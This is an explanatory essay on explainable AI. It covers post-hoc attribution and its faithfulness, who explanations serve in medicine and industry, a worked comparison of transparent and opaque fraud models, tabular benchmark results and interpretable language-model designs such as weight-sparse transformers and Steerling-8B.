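# Explaining models that must stay opaque: approximate explanations as an aid to debugging and discovery

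## What an explanation of a model is, and who it is for

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) studies methods that help people understand why a machine-learning model produces its outputs. Such a model is a formula with adjustable numbers that training sets by fitting the formula to examples. If there are only a few numbers, a person can understand the trained formula by reading it. An image classifier can have many millions, and someone who knew them all still couldn't say why one picture got a high score and another a low one.

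Suppose engineers at a hospital group train a neural network on 100,000 chest X-rays, each labeled by a radiologist as showing pneumonia or not. For a new X-ray, the network outputs a number between 0 and 1, which doctors read as the probability of pneumonia. It is very accurate on X-rays that the engineers held back from training. But all the X-rays come from two hospitals, and technicians at one of them, which treats many more pneumonia patients, put a small metal tag in the corner of every picture. The tag therefore predicts the label, and a network can reach much of its accuracy by detecting the tag. Testing on the held-back X-rays will not reveal the problem, because they come from the same two hospitals. At a third hospital, where nobody uses tags, accuracy could collapse. The tag is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about.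 Engineers have found similar shortcuts in real medical classifiers.

### From a model to an explanation

If the hospital had used a points table based on temperature, age and oxygen level, a doctor could have read it line by line, and a line awarding points for "came from hospital A" would have stood out. That table is a *transparent model*, whose whole calculation a person can read and follow. The X-ray network is an *opaque model*, or black box, which is too large or tangled for anyone to follow directly. Transparency is a matter of degree, since a decision tree with thousands of branches can be read in principle but is too large to follow in practice.

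Engineers can use a *post-hoc explanation* for an opaque model, which is an account of the model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. Most such methods explain one output at a time. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang et al., 2019) sorts them by whether they identify the input features that mattered most, the training example that mattered most, or the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. The last type is called a counterfactual explanation. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that the loan would have been approved if their income had been $5,000 higher. Formally, for a model *f* and an input *x*, the counterfactual is the input *c* closest to *x* for which *f*(*c*) differs from *f*(*x*).

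*Feature attribution*, the most widely used kind of explanation, answers the question about features. If *x* has *d* features, the method returns *d* scores, one for each feature's contribution to the output. It measures these contributions relative to a *baseline*, an input that stands for the features being absent. Suppose the network outputs 0.87 for a patient's X-ray, and the engineers choose as the baseline a plain grey image, for which it outputs 0.20. The method then divides the difference of 0.67 among the parts of the X-ray: 0.50 to the corner with the tag, 0.14 to the lungs and 0.03 to everything else.

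The scores from SHAP, a popular method based on game theory, add up to the gap between the model's output and its output on the baseline. LIME fits a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour around a single case, and *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) points out that its scores do not add up to that gap. The choice of baseline can also change the scores a lot. If the engineers replace the grey image with an average X-ray from the tagged hospital, the tag is present in both the picture and the baseline, and its score drops to about zero even though the network has not changed.

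How much to trust these numbers depends on the explanation's *faithfulness*, meaning how well it matches what the model actually computes. The engineers can check this by painting over the tag and running the network again. If the output falls steeply, the attribution gave them a good lead, but if it barely changes, the attribution was misleading, at least about the tag. A heat map that highlighted only the lungs would look more sensible to a radiologist, but it would be wrong for this network. Painting over the tag is only one test. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that researchers have proposed several tests of faithfulness, that none covers everything people mean by the word, and that a method can pass some and fail others.

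### Justifying a decision and questioning a model

A patient who is about to start treatment because of the 0.87 might want to see that attribution to learn why, and an engineer might want to see it to judge whether the network is any good. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, argue that research on explanation has failed to keep these two readers separate. They give each a colour, borrowed from the red and blue teams that attack and defend computer systems in security exercises. The engineer's is RED, for research, explore and debug, and the patient's is BLUE, which stands loosely for responsible models, legal issues, trust and ethics.

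In their scheme, a BLUE explanation is for a lay user, customer or patient, mostly while the model is in use, and it should be easy to understand. A RED explanation is for a developer or researcher, mostly during training. It should be faithful to the model and the data and give the reader something to act on, and it can be as complicated as the reader can handle.

These qualities conflict. A network may combine dozens of weak cues, and a one-sentence explanation will leave most of them out. The patient can use that sentence, but the engineer may need a cue it omits. An explanation can also succeed for one of them and fail for the other. An attribution that puts most of the weight on a metal tag is useful to the engineer but doesn't justify the model's output to the patient, while a reassuring map of the lungs may satisfy the patient and waste the engineer's time.

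Readers of an approximate explanation differ most in what they can do next. The engineer can paint over the tag, collect pictures from a third hospital or retrain the network, so a false lead wastes an afternoon. The patient can do none of this and has to accept the explanation as given. An unreliable method can therefore be useful to an engineer, provided the engineer actually runs the test, even when it would be reckless to give it to a patient.

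Researchers often grade explanations of a model's output on medical images by how well they overlap with the area an expert has marked, such as a tumour. Biecek and Samek argue that a mismatch can mean that either the explanation or the model is bad, and a developer is looking for faults in the model. They also object to reviewers who demand studies with ordinary users for every new method, since a tool for developers may never reach an ordinary user. They want developers to use several methods side by side, because each captures a different aspect of the model.

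Cynthia Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use transparent models instead of explaining opaque ones. Biecek and Samek read her as objecting to explanations used to excuse a model that may not work, and they reply that any model is worth questioning, especially when the stakes are high. That seems right, but it is not a reason to choose an opaque model when a transparent one performs as well.

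They concede that the division is less tidy in practice, since both audiences use SHAP, which they class as "purple". Their complaint that research neglects developers is weaker than the distinction, because it rests on highly cited review articles from 2023. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. About 76% of the papers claimed to show a concrete benefit, such as debugging a model or finding a spurious correlation, and only 11% included a user study. A hand check of 25 answers agreed with the model on 88% of them. The count is based on what papers claimed, so it doesn't measure how good the work was. Still, research for lay users was not crowding out other work at those conferences.

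### The argument in medicine

Doctors and ethicists have argued over much the same distinction. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) summarises and disputes an influential 2021 argument by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam. By their account, Ghassemi and colleagues hold that explanation methods can be useful for understanding how a model behaves across many cases, as a developer or an auditor would, but not for judging its output on a single patient. At the bedside, the argument goes, users too often cannot tell whether an explanation is sensible and fall back on unsupported intuition.

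Suppose the X-ray network's heat map covers the left lung. The doctor sees a cloudy patch there and assumes that the network responded to it, but the map shows only a location, and the network may have responded to a tube or to the texture of the film. A developer can learn more from a thousand maps, because a bright corner in 600 of them is a pattern worth testing. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* quotes the researcher Pranav Rajpurkar as saying, based on a study of such maps, that they are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

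Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection applies mostly to images, where a single pixel means nothing, whereas the features in a patient's record have plain meanings. If an explanation singles out body mass index and glucose, a doctor may well be able to judge whether that makes sense, and can report the case if it does not. They are right to limit the objection this way, but a feature with a clear name can still receive an unfaithful score.

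In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine should put tested accuracy before explainability. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and why lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory about how breast cancer recurs, until clinical trials showed the theory to be false. London concludes that careful testing entitles a doctor to rely on an opaque system, provided the testing covers the specific task, uses data from varied settings and compares the system with existing care. Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt (2024), in *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, call this the double standard argument, because it holds that demanding explanations of software asks more of it than of much accepted medicine. They also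 report a good reply, that evidence for the performance of such software is more likely to be confounded than evidence for a drug. The tagged X-rays are an example, since the excellent accuracy figures mean little outside two hospitals.

The varied test data that London demands would reveal the network's reliance on the tag, but only if someone thought to include a hospital without tags. Even on London's terms, an explanation can suggest which test to run, though it cannot certify the network. Cinà and colleagues similarly argue that developers can use explanations to discard an implausible model before starting a clinical trial, which is slow and expensive.

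People affected by a model's decisions may still have a claim to an explanation. Freyer and colleagues reviewed 44 papers on the ethics of explainability in medical decision support and found 27 against a general requirement and 17 in favour. Some of the 17 argue that nobody can be accountable for a medical decision without giving reasons for it, or that opaque systems leave no one responsible when a patient is harmed. European law also leans towards requiring explanations. Data protection rules entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and Freyer and colleagues read the EU's AI Act as requiring medical decision-support systems to be explainable by design or to come with post-hoc explanations.

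There is a serious case that people affected by a decision are owed reasons, but an approximate attribution may not supply them. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts to judge SHAP explanations against the needs of data protection law. Some called the plots uninformative or too difficult, and two thought them possibly misleading, though others said a customer would at least learn where to inquire further. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests at all. Their earlier work proposed contestability instead, which means giving patients enough information to challenge a recommendation: how the system uses their data, how well it performs, where it may be biased and what part it played in the decision. The trade publication HealthExec reports that Babic and colleagues doubt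 that explanations do much for healthcare, but accept that procedural fairness sometimes requires reasons fixed in advance. In those cases they would use an interpretable model from the start and accept some loss of accuracy. Both proposals aim to meet the duty to affected people without relying on post-hoc explanations.

### Who uses explanations in practice

Organisations had largely settled on developers as the audience for explanations while philosophers were still debating the question. In the first study of its kind, Bhatt and colleagues interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools but hoped they would help with debugging, monitoring, audits and communication. At organisations that did use such tools, machine-learning engineers were the most common readers of the explanations, followed by experts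 such as loan officers and content moderators. Engineers were the audience in five of the eight deployments the study lists.

The interviewees kept explanations in-house because they often clashed with expert judgement, and some took too long to compute or risked leaking private data. Some of the clashes arose because the model had learned a spurious correlation, so the clashes that made explanations unsuitable for customers could help engineers debug the model. For example, one company that analysed video of drivers found that its detector for raised cheeks was relying on the mouth, because people who raise their cheeks are usually smiling. Its engineers could study heat maps for one video at a time, but found no sensible way to combine them across 100 million frames.

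Those interviews are now history, and most of the organisations using the tools belonged to a single non-profit network, the Partnership on AI. Later studies are small but mostly point the same way. In interviews for *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024), developers used attributions chiefly while building models, and some people who merely worked with the finished systems had never heard of XAI. One developer had built a model for the sake of its explanation, since the team already knew that the problem occurred and predicting it added little. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 people with experience of post-hoc methods, about 70% of them academics. Respondents could give several answers:

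| Question | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Explanations meant for machine-learning researchers and practitioners | 61.8% |
| Meant for experts in other fields | 50.0% |
| Meant for non-experts | 29.4% |
| Goal: understanding patterns in data | 58.8% |
| Goal: enhancing trust | 58.8% |
| Goal: debugging and improving models | 52.9% |
| Goal: complying with regulations | 8.8% |

Developers are still the main audience for explanations in this survey, but trust is as common a goal as finding patterns in data, so plenty of people still want explanations for justification.

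Opinions of the tools vary. In the same survey, 44.1% of respondents said explanations had helped significantly and another 32.4% said moderately, though satisfied users may have been more likely to respond. Only 4 of the 15 experts interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) said their methods met their goals. Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) conducted 15 interviews with engineers and product owners at nine news organisations for *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* and found that explainability was rarely a priority, because daily operations came first.

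Developers can also be careless readers of explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite earlier research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations that they misunderstood and misused. In their own survey, 23.5% of respondents had not evaluated whether their explanations were correct. Most of these respondents assumed the explanations were correct because they matched their expectations.

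## Checking whether a transparent model is accurate enough

A team that can use a transparent model doesn't need a post-hoc explanation, because the model's own calculation is the explanation. So before choosing an explanation method, developers should find out how much accuracy they would lose by using a transparent model. They train transparent and opaque models on the same data, then measure the difference in accuracy and the uncertainty in that difference. Then they work out what the difference means in practice and compare it with the drawbacks of relying on a model that nobody can read.

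For example, a payments company that wants to detect fraud might have 2,000 fraudulent payments in every million, and investigators with time to check 10,000 of the million.

### The transparent candidates

A *generalized additive model* (GAM) gives each feature its own score and adds the scores up:

total = *β*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

Here *β*₀ is a constant and each *f* is a curve that turns the value of one feature into a score. For a yes-or-no question, the total is the log-odds, which a fixed formula converts into a probability. Suppose the constant is −6.2, which alone gives a fraud probability of 0.2%. A new device adds 2.1, the size of the payment adds 1.5, and the age of the account subtracts 0.8. The total is −3.4, a probability of about 3%. An analyst can plot every curve to see how the model will treat any payment, although some kinds of exact attribution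 are hard to compute even for additive models.

The *explainable boosting machine* (EBM), which *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) credits to Microsoft Research, is a GAM that builds its curves from many small decision trees. Training takes one feature at a time, fits a small tree to the remaining errors and adds a fraction of that tree to the feature's curve, cycling through the features for many rounds. An EBM can also include scores for pairs of features, which analysts view as heat maps. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when the answer depends on many features in combination. If a payment is suspicious only when the device is new, the merchant is foreign and the amount is a round number, scores for single features and pairs can only approximate the pattern.

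A decision tree consists of questions, such as whether the device is new, and each answer leads to another question or to a final output. Ordinary training software picks the best question at each step and never revises earlier choices. Newer software for *sparse* trees searches for the best tree as a whole, with a penalty for each additional branch, so the result is usually smaller. A rule list is simpler still, a fixed sequence of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits the case determines the output. For example: if someone used the card in two countries within an hour, raise an alert; otherwise, if the device is new and the amount is over 2,000 euros, raise an alert; otherwise, let the payment through.

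*Symbolic regression* searches for a short formula that fits the data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with the simplest models, moving up through generalized additive models (GAMs) to more complex ones, and measuring how much performance improves at each step.

### Measuring the difference

Every candidate needs the same training cases, the same test cases and a similar amount of tuning (trying out different settings for the training procedure). Otherwise the comparison partly measures how hard the developers worked on each model. For example, earlier researchers had found that a neural version of the GAM could beat the EBM, but when Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared transparent methods in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, they found that the EBM was often better. They attributed the difference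 to the earlier researchers' settings, which had not allowed the EBM to use any pairs of features.

Their procedure is a reasonable template. They split each dataset four times into 50% for training, 25% for choosing settings and 25% for testing. Each method got up to 50 attempts to find good settings, within a time limit. A payments company should also test on later months than it trains on, because criminals change their methods.

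Suppose the company does all this and lets each model pick the 10,000 most suspicious payments in a test set of a million. The number of alerts has to be equal, because any model can catch more fraud by raising more alarms. The opaque model catches 1,600 of the 2,000 frauds (80%) and the best transparent model catches 1,520 (76%). The 80 additional frauds could still be partly luck. To find out, the company counts the frauds on which the models disagree:

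| | Transparent model catches it | Transparent model misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque model catches it | 1,440 | 160 |
| Opaque model misses it | 80 | 320 |

If *b* = 160 and *c* = 80 are the counts of the two kinds of disagreement among *n* = 2,000 frauds, the standard error of the difference is the square root of *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*, which is about 15. The 95% interval is therefore about 80 ± 30, or 50 to 110 additional frauds. Treating the two results as coming from separate sets of payments would give a much wider interval, 29 to 131, because it ignores that both models were tested on the same easy and hard cases.

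The company would learn very little from a test set with only 200 frauds and the same percentages. Scaled up to 2,000 frauds, the interval would run from 15 fewer to 175 more. The calculation also treats the two trained models as fixed, so the company should retrain them on several splits to see whether the gap persists.

Researchers use the same idea to compare methods across many datasets. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that, on 49 datasets, the opaque model TabPFN averaged 0.854 and XGBoost, a popular method that adds up hundreds of decision trees, averaged 0.828. The difference was 0.026, with a 95% interval of 0.010 to 0.047 computed from the paired difference on each dataset. That interval describes the average difference over datasets like those 49, so the payments company can't use it to predict how the two methods will compare on its own data.

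### Weighing the difference against the cost of opacity

If each fraud costs the company 500 euros, catching 80 more is worth 40,000 euros per million payments, with a range of 25,000 to 55,000. The drawbacks of opacity are harder to estimate in euros. They include the time engineers spend on explanations and audits, the trouble of answering customers whose payments the company blocked, and the chance of a serious fault in the model that nobody notices.

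Suppose the company handles a million payments a year, the additional audits cost 15,000 euros a year, and the opaque model brings a 5% yearly chance of an undetected fault that would cost 400,000 euros. The expected cost of opacity is then 15,000 + 20,000 = 35,000 euros a year, and the opaque model is barely worth using. If the average fraud cost 5,000 euros instead, the gain would be 400,000 euros and the opaque model would clearly be worth using. The 5% is a guess, and the decision depends on it in the first case.

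A medical case shows why the guess shouldn't be zero. In the 1990s, researchers in the United States trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a rule-based model trained on the same data contained a readable rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous. The patients with asthma had done well because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, and a hospital that relied on the rule would have sent them home. The researchers worried that the neural network had picked up the same pattern, and perhaps others they didn't know about, so they decided not to use it on patients.

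In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Rich Caruana and colleagues trained a GAM that included terms for pairs of features on the same pneumonia data. It was about as accurate as the opaque models they compared it with, and its score for asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Because that score was a separate term in a sum, doctors could see it, and the developers could remove or correct it without retraining the rest.

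As with the tagged X-rays, testing on held-back cases could not have revealed this fault, because those patients had received the same intensive care. Someone could have found it in the neural network by switching the asthma entry on and off and watching the output, but only if they already suspected asthma. With the GAM, a doctor only had to read the list of terms and know enough medicine to notice that one was wrong.

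### Rudin's argument and its critics

Rudin argued in 2019 that developers rarely face this choice, since a transparent model can usually match an opaque one. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, set out her case and dispute parts of it. By their account, she thinks post-hoc explanations are unfaithful, incomplete and mostly unhelpful, and could hide, for example, racial bias in decisions about medical treatment. She also thinks skilled analysts can improve a transparent model by studying the data and building better features, and that a transparent model can use any genuine pattern that an opaque one uses.

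Rudin's most general argument is that on most real problems a great many models fit almost equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. These models make up the *Rashomon set*. If *L*(*f*) is the error of a model *f*, and *L*\* is the lowest error of any model under consideration, the set contains every model for which *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*\* + *ε*, where *ε* is the loss of accuracy the developers are willing to accept. In the fraud example, the transparent model belongs to the set if the company can accept catching four percentage points less fraud, but not if it can accept only one.

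Crook and colleagues reply that Rudin gives no rigorous argument that Rashomon sets are usually large, or that large ones contain simple models. An accurate decision tree may also be too large to read, and even if a simple, accurate model exists, it may be too hard to find. Finding the best decision tree is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. They also point out that decades of work on hand-built features failed to produce good models of images and language, and that deep networks later succeeded.

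Crook and colleagues' most useful point is that developers should ask what each approach could achieve with the same time, money and expertise. Rudin instead compares an opaque model and a quick explanation of it with a transparent model that experts have refined over many rounds. With more time, a team may be able to improve both accuracy and explainability, but at any given deadline it may have to give up some of one for the other. Crook and colleagues agree with Rudin that high stakes justify spending more time.

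They also suggest that explainability may matter most in courts, while performance might take priority in medicine. The asthma case gives reason to doubt the claim about medicine, since the most accurate model in testing might have been dangerous in a hospital. But their criticism of the Rashomon argument is sound. The argument is a good reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that the search will succeed. If the payments company finds an accurate transparent model, that settles the question for its data, but a failed search shows only that the company couldn't find one in the time it had.

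The Rashomon set also limits what people can learn from a transparent model. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) describes GAMs that predict demand for rental bicycles about equally well but have noticeably different curves. Although each set of curves shows exactly how its own model makes predictions, they can't all be an exact account of why people rent bicycles.

### How large the gap is on tabular data

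Rudin's view has the most support on tabular data, which is data in rows and columns, such as patient records or payments. *General Pitfalls* cites work by the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed published comparisons on real tabular data and found that neither GAMs nor neural networks consistently performed better. GAMs were particularly competitive on small datasets.

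Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, ran a more controlled comparison of seven kinds of GAM and seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets, with a search for good settings that took 68,500 runs. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. This refutes the belief that only opaque models can be accurate, but opaque models could still be more accurate on average or on a particular dataset.

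Billa and colleagues tested 16 transparent methods, nine for predicting numbers and seven for yes-or-no questions, on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression did best at predicting numbers. On yes-or-no questions, the EBM had a slight lead and most of the others were hard to tell apart, so a team has to try several. Sparse trees were smaller than ordinary trees and about as accurate, but took roughly 100 times as long to train. Because the study includes no opaque models, it doesn't measure how much accuracy any of these methods gives up.

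TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 tabular datasets, includes both kinds. It ranks methods by Elo, the rating system used in chess. A method rated 400 points above another should beat it in about 91% of comparisons (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). A second measure is the percentage by which the best method's error on each dataset is lower than a given method's, averaged over the datasets. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard as of October 2026. "Ensembled" means that the entry combines several tuned versions of the method.

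| Method | Elo, all 51 datasets | Average gap to best | Elo, 13 datasets with numbers to predict | Average gap to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4.4% | 2,395 | 0.7% |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 17.1% | 1,515 | 10.6% |
| XGBoost, tuned and ensembled (boosted trees) | 1,359 | 17.8% | 1,444 | 11.1% |
| EBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,254 | 20.6% | 1,150 | 16.4% |
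| EBM, tuned | 1,220 | 21.2% | 1,105 | 16.9% |
| Linear model, tuned and ensembled | 988 | 33.8% | 435 | 38.7% |

The ensembled EBM is 105 points behind XGBoost, so XGBoost should win about 65% of their comparisons, but the difference in error is small. AUC, a common measure for yes-or-no questions, is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If an EBM had an AUC of 0.900 on some dataset, XGBoost would have about 0.903, based on the average gaps. The conversion is rough because the averages mix several measures of error. Tuning matters as much as the type of model. With default settings, XGBoost scores 1,209, below both EBMs in the table.

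Most of the EBM's disadvantage comes from the 13 datasets where the task is to predict a number. On those, its average rank among the 99 entries was 65, against 41 for XGBoost. On the other 38 datasets, the published averages imply a rank of about 51 for the EBM and 45 for XGBoost.

The gap to the best opaque models is much larger. A *tabular foundation model* is a neural network that developers train once, usually on a huge number of synthetic tables. Given a new table, it takes in the labeled and unlabeled rows together and predicts the missing labels in a single pass, without further training (Neuralk-AI Research Team, 2026, *Seldon TFM family*). When *TabArena* (2025) introduced the benchmark, tuned neural networks and boosted trees led, and the foundation model TabPFNv2 was well behind. By October 2026, foundation models held all of the top ten places. Kumo-Tabular, the leader, should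 beat the ensembled EBM on about 98% of comparisons. Where the EBM had an AUC of 0.900, the same rough conversion gives Kumo-Tabular about 0.917. *TabTune* (2025) reported that the accuracy of the foundation models of its time was typically 2 to 4 percentage points higher than that of boosted trees.

So the claim that transparent models lose almost no accuracy on tabular data was reasonable when they were compared with boosted trees, but it no longer holds on average against the best models. The leaderboard may overstate the gap, though, because it compares automatic methods on fixed columns and leaves out the patient work on features that Rudin recommends. That work might help the foundation model too. Whether a difference like that between 0.900 and 0.917 matters depends on the application, and the payments company can find out by adding a foundation model to its own comparison. It should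 also time the model. The Neuralk-AI team reports that the ten best entries took from under 0.1 to over 8 seconds to process 1,000 rows. At the slowest speed, a million payments would take over two hours.

To make foundation models easier to inspect, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replaced the models' last layer so that every prediction is a weighted average of the labels in the training data. On 55 datasets the altered models performed about as well as existing ones. An investigator could see which past payments counted most towards an alert, but not why the model treated them as similar to the flagged payment, because the earlier layers, which determine similarity, are still an opaque neural network.

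## Where performance has ruled out transparent models

Transparent models are often accurate enough to be worth using on tabular data, but they usually fall well short on text, images and chess positions. In several of these fields, people have built a more readable alternative and measured how much worse it performed.

### Language models with few connections

A large language model is a neural network that predicts missing or upcoming text. Almost all are *transformers*, which pass the text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains neurons, which compute numbers by applying adjustable weights to the numbers from earlier layers. In an ordinary "dense" transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron depends on many others and typically responds to several unrelated things. Even a simple rule, such as closing a quotation with the same mark that opened it, can involve a large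 part of the network.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by training transformers in which almost every weight is zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so most neurons had only a few connections to trace.

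The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task they looked for the smallest *circuit*, meaning a set of units that can do the task with every other unit frozen at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall prediction error. When the researchers froze the circuit and left the rest of the network running, performance collapsed, which showed that the network was using those units.

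The circuit for closing quotations has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. Several layers later, an attention head (a component that copies information from earlier in the text) uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value. The network then outputs the matching mark. The circuit for another task was clear enough for the researchers to predict that the model would miscount brackets in long lists.

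Even these models are only partly readable. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The main units of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the simplified description leaves out other units with 1,217 more connections. They expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, and accept that some behaviour may have no simple description.

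A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as a dense model of equal capability. If the dense model cost $1 million to train, the sparse one would cost between $100 million and $1 billion.

Some of this inefficiency is due to hardware. AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. By Gao and colleagues' figures, Nvidia's H100 chip does this about 16 times faster than it does other arithmetic, and a network with scattered nonzero weights mostly can't benefit. A chip built for sparse networks would still be at a disadvantage, because the wiring that delivers each weight separately takes up space. Better training methods could reduce other inefficiencies. For instance, many neurons are currently wasted because they stop responding to anything during training.

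Gao and colleagues conclude that weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They want to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion weights, in the hope that dense models contain similar circuits. They also suggest training a sparse model alongside a dense one to explain a single important behaviour, such as deception. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that training weight-sparse models still takes far more computing than ordinary training, and that it is hard to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

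### Cheaper ways to make a network sparse

Sparsity requires less extra computation when developers limit how many units are active at once and leave the connections dense. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) force each layer to express its activity as a small selection from a very large, fixed dictionary of features. They estimate that at 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), their model takes 8 to 14 times as much computation to train as an equally capable dense one. It needed 20 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words) to reach roughly the prediction error that a dense model reached after 3 billion. It is also harder to read than a weight-sparse model because, although a person can often say what a feature stands for, the calculation that connects one layer's features to the next is still dense.

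Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, are more optimistic. They trained small five-layer models on children's stories, and in their main model only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer can be active for a given token. To test how readable the neurons are, they had a language model describe what a neuron responds to and then predict from the description which new passages would activate it. The predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons from a dense model with the same prediction error and 50% for guessing.

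They also measured how much width makes up for sparsity. Across 35 models, the prediction error *L* roughly followed the formula

*L* = 1.696 × *M*^(−0.038) × *K*^(−0.015)

where *M* measures the number of neurons in a layer and *K* is the number that can be active. Cutting *K* from 64 to 8 therefore takes about 2.3 times as many neurons if the error is to stay the same. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that very sparse language models may not have to give up any performance. But their formula comes from tiny models and very simple text, so the roughly tenfold cost that Mack and colleagues estimate is a better guide to what a larger model would need.

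### Steerling-8B

The company Guide Labs took a different approach with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. It left most of the network dense and made only the last step readable. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe the design. A language model ordinarily turns the text so far into a list of numbers, *h*, and uses *h* to compute a score for each token that could come next. Steerling first splits *h* into three parts:

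*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*

The first part, *k*, comes from a list of known concepts, such as Mediterranean cuisine or a formal tone. Guide Labs built an automatic system to label the training text with these concepts, then trained the network to recognise them. The second part, *u*, comes from concepts that the network found without labels. The residual, *ε*, is whatever remains. According to Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, the network has about 33,000 known concepts and 100,000 discovered ones. At most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts contribute at any one time.

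Because the last step uses only multiplication and addition, each token's score splits in the same way. Suppose "goal" has a score of 6.0, with 3.1 from the concept "football", 1.2 from other known concepts, 1.1 from discovered concepts and 0.6 from the residual. Removing "football" from the sum and changing nothing else lowers the score by exactly 3.1. In an ordinary network, removing a feature may change the score by a different amount than the attribution gives.

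Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling's average score is within about 10% of similar-sized models that took 2 to 16 times as much computing to train. Their results, in percent, are:

| Model | Average on seven benchmarks | Average on six benchmarks after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
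| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling scores 11% below the other models' average of 57.8 in the first column, and 23% below the best of them. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, it is 26% below the average. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap is due to the concept layer, because the models also differ in training data and computing. Guide Labs traced some of Steerling's early weaknesses to other mistakes, including too little mathematics and code in the training text, and further training only partly corrected them. The other models are all old and far behind the best of 2026.

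A fairer test is to train the same network with and without the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues did this with smaller language models of two kinds, over a thousandfold range of computing budgets. They found a small, fixed offset in how performance scales, and no penalty that grew with size. This is plausible, since the list of concepts stays the same length while the rest of the network grows. The concept layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model and 4% in Steerling, and would make up less than 1% in the largest models.

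The curves that Madsen and colleagues fitted are less convincing. Extrapolated to unlimited computing, the curves imply that models with a concept layer would be more accurate than those without, with an error of 1.193 against 1.857 for one of the two kinds of model. It is hard to see why an added constraint would improve accuracy. Madsen and colleagues suspect that the smallest concept models distort the slopes, because those models consist mostly of concept layer. The experiments show no sign of a growing penalty up to the sizes tested, but they are weak evidence about much larger models.

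### What stays opaque in Steerling

About 96% of Steerling's parameters are outside the concept layer, mostly in a dense transformer that computes which concepts apply. A user can see that "football" raised the score for "goal", but not how the network got from the text to "football". Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

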